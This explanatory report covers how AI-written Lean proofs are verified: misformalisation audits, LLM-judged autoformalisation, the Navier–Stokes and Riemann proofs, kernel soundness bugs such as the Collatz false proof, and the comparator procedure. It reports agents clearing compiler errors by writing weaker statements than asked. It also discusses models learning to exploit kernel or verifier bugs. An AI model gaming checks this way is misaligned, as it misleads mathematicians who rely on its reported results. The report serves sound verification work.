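The error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is semantic because it comes from overlooking how Lean defines natural numbers. Knowing Lean well would prevent that kind of mistake, but avoiding the errors in the last three rows requires knowledge of the mathematics or its history.

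The counts include only the errors that people found, and errors that make a statement false are probably over-represented. AlphaProof, an automated prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove everything in the collection, and its successes mostly reveal misformalisations. When a conjecture that has been open for decades is settled in seconds, its Lean version is usually wrong. This check would miss a subtly weakened statement that is still hard to prove. The maintainers also require human review, and they ask anyone who adds a definition to prove small facts about it. More than a third of the collection consists of such tests and basic facts.

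An audit of 100 statements from an early release found that at least 14 were unfaithful to the intended problem. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. So about 3% could have produced a false positive, though a third of the sample was simple tests, which are easier to state correctly than research problems.

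### Measuring the gap between compiling and meaning the right thing

Translating ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language by machine is called autoformalisation, and language models increasingly do it. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond Compilation* on 227 statements from four university textbooks. The systems had to translate only the statements and put `sorry` where the proofs would go.

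Several Lean translations of the same sentence can be equally good, so there is no single correct answer to compare against. Zhang and colleagues instead accept a translation if it compiles and two older language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. For the two newest systems, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

| System | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
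| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent with drafting, search and compiler feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The agent's compile and acceptance rates differ by 29.5 percentage points because 67 of the 198 translations that compiled were not accepted. Three human reviewers checked all 67, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors. An expert who checked 70 of the accepted translations found three more errors. If that rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, about 60 of the 198 that compiled (30%) don't state what the textbook states.

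One of the confirmed errors concerns the claim that a nonempty set of real $n\times n$ matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent translated this almost word for word. But Mathlib assigns every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix for those that have none in ordinary mathematics. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The three humans disagreed even more, with grades of 10, 5 and 2.

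Compiler feedback caused much of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 only this tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number of those that failed the faithfulness test rose from 9 to 76. The error messages concern syntax and types, so an agent can clear them by writing a simpler claim than the textbook's. Across all set-ups with feedback, 83% of translations from runs of one or two steps were accepted, compared with 12% from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Harder statements take more steps, so the length of the run may not be the cause of the lower acceptance rate.

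### Judging translators that are better than the judge

Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the second judge rarely changed the verdict and the two don't amount to independent checks. On a separate random sample, the judges' combined verdict matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases.

The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these with access to Lean and found most of the rejections wrong. They attributed 32 to judge errors, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, seven to one or the other, and only four to translation errors.

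This is the base-rate problem again, applied to rejections. Suppose a share $e$ of the compiling translations are wrong, and the judge rejects a share $f$ of the right ones and accepts a share $m$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{share of rejections that are real errors}=\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

As translators improve, a smaller share of the same judge's rejections are real errors. If the judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong.

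The acceptance rate of 83% therefore probably understates what the newest models can do on textbook statements. The size of the understatement is harder to estimate because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and the textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The two-model review also missed about one in six real errors when tested against human labels.

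Mohammad and Sheikh report a similar figure for harder material. In their pilot study, at least 19% of the statements that an autoformaliser produced for graduate-level analysis had "drifted" from the original. They then planted errors in Lean statements and compared ways of finding them, with each method set to wrongly flag about 3% of the faithful statements. Checking whether Lean could prove the statement found 41% of the errors, a language model acting as judge found 63%, and their own method found 90%.

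Their method uses a language model to generate facts that should or should not follow from the English sentence, then uses Lean to test whether they follow from the formal one. For example, version A of the extreme value theorem should imply that $f$ never exceeds some fixed number on $K$.

The definition behind this method is too permissive. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formal statement as faithful if Lean's axioms prove it equivalent to a version that mathematicians would accept. But any two theorems are equivalent by this standard, because each follows from the axioms without the other. The trivial version C therefore counts as a faithful rendering of the extreme value theorem. In practice the method can still distinguish the two, because each proof search stops after 30 seconds, usually too soon to find a long independent proof. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in one of their checks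 by requiring the proof in each direction to use the other statement.

### Checks for vacuous and false statements

Some misformalisations can be found without knowing what the author meant. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote programs to look for them in 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all.

One program checks for contradictory hypotheses by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. A theorem of the form "if P, then Q" is vacuous if P is impossible, since it is then true whatever Q is. If the program finds a contradiction, a prover could solve the problem without doing any of the intended mathematics.

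An early version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, contained a formal statement with a hypothesis that no sequence could meet. The hypothesis was meant to make $N$ the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no number below $N$ be a period. For positive $N$, those numbers include 0, and every sequence has period 0 because shifting it by 0 places changes nothing. Any conclusion therefore followed from the hypothesis.

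Another program searches for counterexamples by trying concrete values. Setting every variable except $n$ to 0 would immediately disprove Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A third program looks for axioms and unfinished proofs that would let a prover assume what it is supposed to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 398 defects with machine-checkable certificates.

Most of the 4,833 findings are only warnings. Many concern operations that Lean defines for all inputs for convenience. In Lean, $2/0$ is 0, the square root of $-1$ is 0 in the real numbers, and $2-3$ is 0 in the natural numbers. A statement that uses these operations may be fine if its hypotheses rule out such inputs. The totals don't give an error rate either, because several of the 13 versions are copies of the same collection.

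The programs also flag variables that a statement introduces but never uses. This should catch another error by the agent in *Beyond Compilation*. In the textbook, an analytic function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and maps every loop in its domain to one that can shrink to a point without passing through zero. The agent's version of the second condition introduces each loop but never uses it, so the condition always holds.

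Version C of the extreme value theorem would pass all of these checks because its hypotheses are consistent, it has no counterexample, and it uses all its variables. Failing a certified check proves that something is wrong with a statement, but passing them all is weak evidence that it is right.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Lean code that accompanies a paper may prove a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at the time.

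In his Xena post, Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but not the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and it seems to Buzzard that the company published before some formalisations were finished.

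For the other 250 or so, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the written one. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that nobody had done this systematically, but he saw no reason to expect mismatches. The comparison is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the code kept errors out, because all three withdrawals resulted from a single mistake. About 55% of the papers had no code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one without it. A better argument for Lean is that its kernel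 would reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign.

OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts within days. Liu, who works on an agent that checks proofs written in English, reports that the agent found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. A theorem can still be true if its written proof contains a mistake, and the written proof can contain mistakes even when the Lean proof is correct.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

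The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof turns on that difference, and on whether the theorem is the one that mathematicians wanted. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid with velocity $u$, pressure $p$ and viscosity $\nu$ under an external force $f$:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

A solution "blows up" if it starts smooth but the velocity grows without limit within a finite time. Whether this can happen in three dimensions is one of the Millennium Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of blow-up for a fluid driven by a smooth external force. About 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another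 17 hours.

The theorem has been proved in Lean, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, dispute whether the Lean proof is any evidence that the written proof is correct. They give a small example. The polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$, because it equals $(x+1)(x-1)^2$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a Lean proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted even though the written proof was still wrong.

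They found two such mismatches in OpenAI's work. In Lemma 8.6, the written paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function $N^{-1}F$ using the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, where $N^{-1}$ undoes differentiation in a certain direction. The closest Lean result needs $m+5$. The other mismatch is in a bound on a pressure term, where the Lean version includes an additional quantity and uses a different argument that avoids a theorem the written proof takes from the literature.

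The first mismatch looks harmless, because four extra derivatives are enough and the Lean proof uses one more than it needs. If the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ are bounded, the part of $F$ at frequency $k$ shrinks at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. By an earlier estimate in the paper, undoing the differentiation weakens this bound by at most one power of $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives weakens it by $m$ more, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. The frequencies are two-dimensional, so the sum of these bounds is finite, as it would be for any exponent below $-2$.

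Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Their examples concern the proof, although Liu cites their paper as a challenge to the formal statement. Anyone who only wants to know whether the forced equations can blow up can rely on Lean, but a mathematician who wants to use the written Lemma 8.6 in other work has to check it in the usual way. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and they show that this task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. That result is about all possible texts, so people can still compare one particular paper with its code.

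The objection to the theorem itself is that most experts wanted an answer without an external force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, written for Scientific American, Howlett reports that the mathematician Luis Silvestre considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem unsolved. On September 18, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a highly contrived force.

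OpenAI's theorem does match the official problem. Charles Fefferman's text from 2000 offers four alternatives, and the two that ask for blow-up, C and D, allow a force. Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa laid out a method for building such forces, told Howlett that including a force makes sense because all known fluids are subject to one. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the formal statement from that collection and changed only technical details such as notation. Using a statement written before the proof is a useful safeguard, because it can't have been written to suit the proof.

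Both replies can be right. The Lean statement faithfully translates Fefferman's text, but that text differs from the question most specialists had in mind, and no comparison of the Lean with the text would reveal the difference. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without a force, supported by about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes that the numerical part of that proof had not been released, so the available Lean code doesn't yet cover the whole argument.

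### A statement that rests on 5,600 lines of definitions

The classification of finite simple groups sounds simple to state, but it is much harder to check than the Navier–Stokes statement, which is short enough for an expert to read. A group is a set with an operation that behaves like combining symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem states that each of them either belongs to one of several infinite families or is among 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the theorem.

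To know what Axiom proved, a reader needs the definition of every family and every sporadic group, and Mathlib lacks most of these definitions. According to Buzzard's Xena post, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

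Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This reasoning works for many possible errors. If the code for the largest sporadic group, the Monster, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The statement "every finite simple group is on the list" would then be false, and the kernel would not accept a proof of it.

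The argument fails for errors in the other direction. If one definition were too broad and included groups that don't belong in the family, the statement would be weaker but still true, and easier to prove. In the extreme case, a "family" that included every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial. People would probably notice if a proof that takes 15,000 pages on paper became trivial, but a slightly broad definition would be much harder to spot. They can find it by reading the 5,600 lines, or by proving small facts about each definition, such as the number of elements in each sporadic group.

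Open conjectures lack even this partial protection. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Until someone proves or refutes the conjecture, only checking those lines directly can show whether they describe the right one.

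## Errors in the proof checker itself

Someone who read all 5,600 lines of definitions and found them correct would still have to trust the software that accepted Axiom's proof. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of a famous conjecture because the kernel had a bug. Such bugs are much rarer than misformalisations, but a single one is enough to prove any statement.

### What a reader has to trust

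Besides the statement, someone who relies on a Lean proof is trusting three or four other things.

| Trusted part | What can go wrong | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | Someone adds a false axiom or leaves a proof unfinished | List the axioms behind the theorem |
| Compiler (in some proofs only) | Compiled code gives a different answer from the definition it implements | Look for an extra axiom in the same list |
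| Build, which turns source files into checked theorems | Code that runs during the build gets a theorem past the kernel or changes what a statement means | Replay the proof separately and compare the statement with a trusted copy |
| Kernel | A missing check lets an invalid proof through | Replay the proof in other kernels |

Unfinished proofs are the simplest problem. Lean's editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the theorem uses a lemma whose proof is just the placeholder `sorry`. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean turns every such gap into an axiom called `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` shows the gap because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas.

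An ordinary theorem in Lean depends on at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets equivalent objects be treated as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type. Any other axiom is an extra assumption. In a discussion on Lean's chat forum, Rute (2025) acknowledged that an added axiom might stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but thought that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

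The list of axioms a proof depends on can also change harmlessly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line proof that depends on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, because the newer version finds a different library proof of the same fact.

Compiler-based evaluation is for proofs that involve long calculations, which the kernel can do step by step but may do slowly. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and adds the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof.

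*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one such failure. While testing GPT-5.6 for code review, Ilunga's team found a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version sometimes gave a different answer from its logical definition. This produced a contradiction, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. The team used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean marked with blue ticks. The proof relied on an extra axiom that was false, and `#print axioms` listed it. The kernel made no mistake, since the theorem does follow from that axiom. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. A second kernel could not have checked the calculation, because external checkers have no access to Lean's compiler and can only reject the extra axiom.

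Compiling a Lean file is a risk because the file can contain programs that run during compilation. Mathematicians use such programs for notation and automated tactics, but a program could also add a theorem without sending it to the kernel to be checked. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for both.

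### Buzzard's other three questions

Buzzard asks four questions about a Lean proof, the first two being whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. The second can be hard for an outsider to answer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His post for Xena says that he put the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled.

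Compiling takes a lot of computing because Lean must rerun every proof-building command, including those that search for a proof, before the kernel has anything to check.

The third and fourth criteria in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) are that the code proves exactly the statement the reader has approved and that the proof is valid. A successful build is good evidence of both if the author is honest, but both need separate checks if the author might be dishonest or is an AI system whose code nobody has read.

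### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

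Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anyone who can prove `False` can prove both the Collatz conjecture and its negation, so the disproof showed nothing about the conjecture. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the Lean team pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. A corrected version, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), came out the same day.

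The fault was that Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its objects. The type is nested if its definition refers to itself inside another type, as when a tree consists of a node and a list of smaller trees. An honest author would not normally have noticed the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks that part first. Exploiting it required a program that bypassed the earlier stage.

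Nanoda did examine the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it wrongly accepted an expression there because of an unrelated bug, a missing check on a different kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix was about a week old, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

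An author who knows about bugs in two kernels, or an AI system that keeps trying until both kernels accept, can produce an invalid proof that passes both every time. In these cases the kernels are not independent filters, even if their bugs are unrelated.

A third kernel, lean4lean, would also have failed, because its code for inductive types was a port of the official kernel's code and had the same bug.

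### More bugs, found with AI

Earlier in July, Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting this one required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

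The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on August 10, list five soundness bugs and a possible sixth. Two of the five, including the Collatz bug, could get past even Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs unless the user also ran a second kernel.

Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean and formerly known as Coq, also had bugs. Earlier in 2026, people working with Claude had found seven in its kernel.

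Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames soundness bugs on building complicated features like nested definitions and recursive functions into the kernel, as Lean and Rocq do. Isabelle, the proof assistant Paulson works on, derives these features from simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson accepts that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but far fewer than some other systems.

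Paulson also doubts the value of second checkers, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days after that post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every one of the bugs found with OpenAI's help, which shows that an up-to-date second checker can block proofs that exploit such bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had also reported a soundness bug, found during an attempt to prove a Lean kernel correct. These reports don't quite answer Paulson, because people found the bugs by studying the kernels, not because a second checker rejected a proof that someone believed.

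### Exporting, comparing and replaying

Lean's recommended procedure for untrusted proofs uses a program called comparator:

1. Someone the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of its proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot affect the rest of the computer.
3. Comparator exports the finished statement and proof as plain data, which cannot run code.
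4. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the exported statement matches the challenge and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. One or more kernels replay the proof from the exported data.

Step 4 answers Buzzard's third question, and step 5 answers the fourth. The procedure still depends on the sandbox, comparator itself and the challenge file. How much step 5 adds depends on which kernels the user runs. The sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, turn nanoda off, but comparator's public website has run it by default since the Collatz case.

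Adding kernels makes a Collatz-style proof harder to construct, but a kernel proved correct is better still. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all the objects can be interpreted as sets in a way that makes the theorems true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it, provided that set theory is consistent and the program runs as written.

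That second condition could fail if Lean's compiler has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Running both checkers protects against compiler bugs, since Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same one. Both checkers would share any flaw in the algorithm, but the consistency proof is meant to rule out such flaws. Some circularity remains because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A kernel bug could have hidden a gap in it, though the gap would matter only if a false proof could exploit it.

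Since October 2026, a single command has let Lean users recheck a project with four additional kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, offers developers of new kernels 140 valid and 97 invalid test cases. Library size may become the harder problem. De Moura warns that the current method won't work for the libraries of a billion lines or more that some Lean users are proposing.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

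The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 was a severe test of this procedure. It had 17 million lines of mostly AI-written code, and people had good reason to doubt the result at first. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, going through Buzzard's four questions in order.

The statement was the easy part. Mathlib already contained one, which experts had vetted before the proof existed. It concerns the Riemann zeta function $\zeta$, which takes and returns complex numbers:

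$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\ne-2,-4,-6,\dots,\quad s\ne1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The excluded even numbers are the "trivial" zeros. The function has no value at $s=1$ in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to assign it one, so the statement excludes that point too.

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

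Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the state of the checks on the evening of the release. The proof used only the three standard axioms, so it did not rely on compiled calculations, which would have added another axiom. This mattered because Sutherland had compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the compiler bug behind the false Fermat proof. Three kernels besides Lean's own had accepted the whole proof.

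| Kernel | Result on the evening of November 20 |
|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, on the compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |
| nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
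| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Gave no verdict, because they did not support one type in the proof |

By the next day, con-ron and several other checkers had also accepted the proof. A false proof would have had to exploit bugs in Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, and also get past con-leche, whose consistency proof rules out such bugs in its algorithm. The false Collatz disproof only had to get past Lean's kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda.

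The exported proof is also much easier for outsiders to check, because they don't have to compile the source code. The file is about 62 GB, and con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory to check it, a tenth of what Buzzard's borrowed machine had.

### Kernel bugs compared with misformalisation

No one has measured how often kernels fail, but failures seem to be very rare in practice. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls very few soundness bugs over many years, then a short spike in 2026 when AI models became good at finding them. Misformalisations, by contrast, turn up in ordinary work. The audit of *Formal Conjectures* found them in at least 14 of 100 statements. Artificial Wasteland, a small website, used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove.

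AI-written proofs could come to rely on kernel bugs more often than this record suggests. A model trained to get proofs past a kernel could learn to exploit a bug in it, just as models have exploited flawed verifiers in other kinds of training. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI exploitation of Lean's quirks had been rare. A year later, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

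For now, a reader with limited time should spend most of it checking the statement and its definitions, and leave replaying the proof to software. A kernel bug is also easier to recover from than a misformalised statement. Once the bug is fixed, anyone can rerun old proofs through the corrected kernel to find which ones depended on it, but a proof of a misformalised statement will still pass.

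## Formal derivation of empirical claims from stated assumptions

Proof assistants can also check reasoning about planets or chemical reactions. Someone writes the accepted theory as axioms, and a program checks whether a proposed law follows from them. But the axioms of a physical theory are claims about the world, such as Newton's law of gravitation, and they can be false. A valid proof shows that the law follows from the axioms, so it establishes the law only when the axioms are true.

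As a small example, *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) defines a particle in Lean as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, and defines its kinetic energy as $\frac12mv^2$. Lean then verifies a proof that the energy is never negative. The same proof would work if someone had forgotten the ½, and Lean cannot detect that the formula fails near the speed of light.

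They also recommend stating physical assumptions as hypotheses of each theorem rather than as new Lean axioms. A hypothesis stays visible in the theorem's statement and affects only that theorem, whereas two incompatible axioms in a shared library would let anyone using that library prove any statement.

### Dimensions and conservation laws

Two cheaper checks can come before any proof. Kepler's third law gives the time $p$ that two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, a distance $d$ apart, take to circle each other:

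$$p=2\pi\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{G(m_1+m_2)}}$$

A dimensional check compares the units on the two sides. The gravitational constant $G$ has units of m³/(kg·s²), so the right-hand side is a time, as it should be. If someone writes $d^2$ instead of $d^3$, the right-hand side is no longer a time, and the check catches the mistake. The check is much weaker for formulas fitted to data, because a fitted constant can have whatever units make the sides match.

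Checking a formula against a conservation law can catch some errors that checking its units misses. For example, the claim that a planet at distance $r$ from a star of mass $M$ always moves at speed $\sqrt{GM/r}$ has the right units and is true on a circular orbit. But on an elongated orbit, it implies that the planet's energy per kilogram, $\frac12v^2-GM/r$, equals $-GM/(2r)$ and so changes as $r$ changes, which conservation of energy forbids.

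Both checks miss the error in a version of Kepler's third law that has $m_1$ in place of $m_1+m_2$. The units are right, and two bodies circling at constant speed and distance conserve energy whatever their period. The formula is nearly exact for planets, but it gives a period 41% too long for two stars of equal mass.

Some machine-learning models conserve energy by design. Cornelio and colleagues describe Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn an energy function $H$ of position $x$ and momentum $u$, and calculate the motion from $dx/dt=\partial H/\partial u$ and $du/dt=-\partial H/\partial x$. It follows that

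$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}\frac{\partial H}{\partial u}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial u}\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}=0$$

Conservation holds for any $H$ that doesn't depend explicitly on time, including a wrong one, so it is no evidence that the network has learned the right energy.

### Kepler's third law in AI-Descartes

AI-Descartes, an earlier system by several of the same researchers, tests a formula against a whole theory. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, give it these axioms for two bodies at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from their common centre of mass:

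$$m_1d_1=m_2d_2,\quad d=d_1+d_2,\quad F_g=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{d^2},\quad F_c=m_2d_2w^2,\quad F_g=F_c,\quad p=\frac{2\pi}{w}$$

Here $F_g$ is the gravitational force, $F_c$ the centrifugal force and $w$ the rate of rotation. A further axiom requires the masses, distances and period to be positive. The first two equations give $d_2=m_1d/(m_1+m_2)$. Setting the forces equal then gives $w^2=G(m_1+m_2)/d^3$, and substituting the axiom that relates $w$ to the period gives Kepler's law.

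AI-Descartes starts from data. A search program combines the measured quantities using arithmetic and square roots, and returns several formulas that fit. A theorem prover then tests whether each formula follows from the axioms. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues tried this on data for the solar system, for a larger set that included exoplanets, and for binary stars. None of the formulas was derivable. One came very close, but measurement noise had given it $0.9967m_1$ where the theory requires $m_1$.

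A strict test would therefore have rejected everything, so AI-Descartes also measures how far a formula $f$ is from the theory:

$$\beta=\max_{S}\frac{|f-f_B|}{f_B}$$

Here $f_B$ is the value the axioms imply, and $S$ is a range of masses and distances. The prover doesn't need an explicit formula for $f_B$, since the axioms determine its value at every point. A related measure combines the errors at the data points only. For the pairs of stars, the ranking by this measure is the reverse of the ranking by fit.

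| Formula for the period, in rescaled units | Error against data | Error against theory |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of four unrelated-looking terms | 0.0023 | 0.0059 |
| $(\sqrt{d^3}+m_1^3m_2/\sqrt d)/\sqrt{m_1+m_2}$ | 0.0032 | 0.0038 |
| $\sqrt{d^3/(0.9967m_1+m_2)}$ | 0.0058 | 0.0014 |

The third formula was also the only one that stayed accurate when the team extended the range of each variable tenfold. For the solar system, the best formula was $\sqrt{0.1319d^3}$, which leaves out the masses. It is within about 0.5% of the theory for the sun's planets but fails for larger masses.

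The chemistry example concerns gas molecules sticking to a surface. The team replaced each fitted number with an unknown so that noisy constants would not make every proof fail, and the prover searched for values that made the formula derivable. Of the 14 formulas listed, it proved two, found three underivable and ran out of time on nine. Two of those nine have the form of the accepted equation for surfaces with two kinds of site, so a prover's failure to give an answer is weak evidence against a formula.

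### AI-Hilbert and the use of theory during the search

The search program in AI-Descartes does not use the theory. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) combines data and axioms in one search, but its method requires every axiom and law to be a polynomial equation or inequality.

When a law follows from the axioms, AI-Hilbert returns a certificate, which writes the law as a combination of them. Here is a simplified one for a light planet of mass $m$ circling a star of mass $M$, with the period rescaled so that $wp=1$:

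$$GmMp^2-md^3=-p^2(Fd^2-GmM)+p^2d^2(F-mdw^2)+md^3(wp+1)(wp-1)$$

Under the axioms, $Fd^2-GmM$, $F-mdw^2$ and $wp-1$ are all zero. The left side of the certificate must then also be zero, which is Kepler's third law for a planet much lighter than its star. Anyone can check the certificate by multiplying it out.

AI-Hilbert can also use data to discard a bad axiom. Cory-Wright and colleagues gave it five correct axioms for Kepler's law and a wrong formula that AI-Descartes had produced from data on planets orbiting other stars. They allowed the program to use at most five of the six, and it recovered the law using measurements of four pairs of stars. Without the limit, the contradictory axioms would have made every formula count as derivable.

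The theory also reduced the amount of data needed. With noiseless simulated data, AI-Hilbert needed 71 points to find Kepler's law without any axioms and 46 when only the centre-of-mass axiom was missing.

### Missing axioms and trivial proofs

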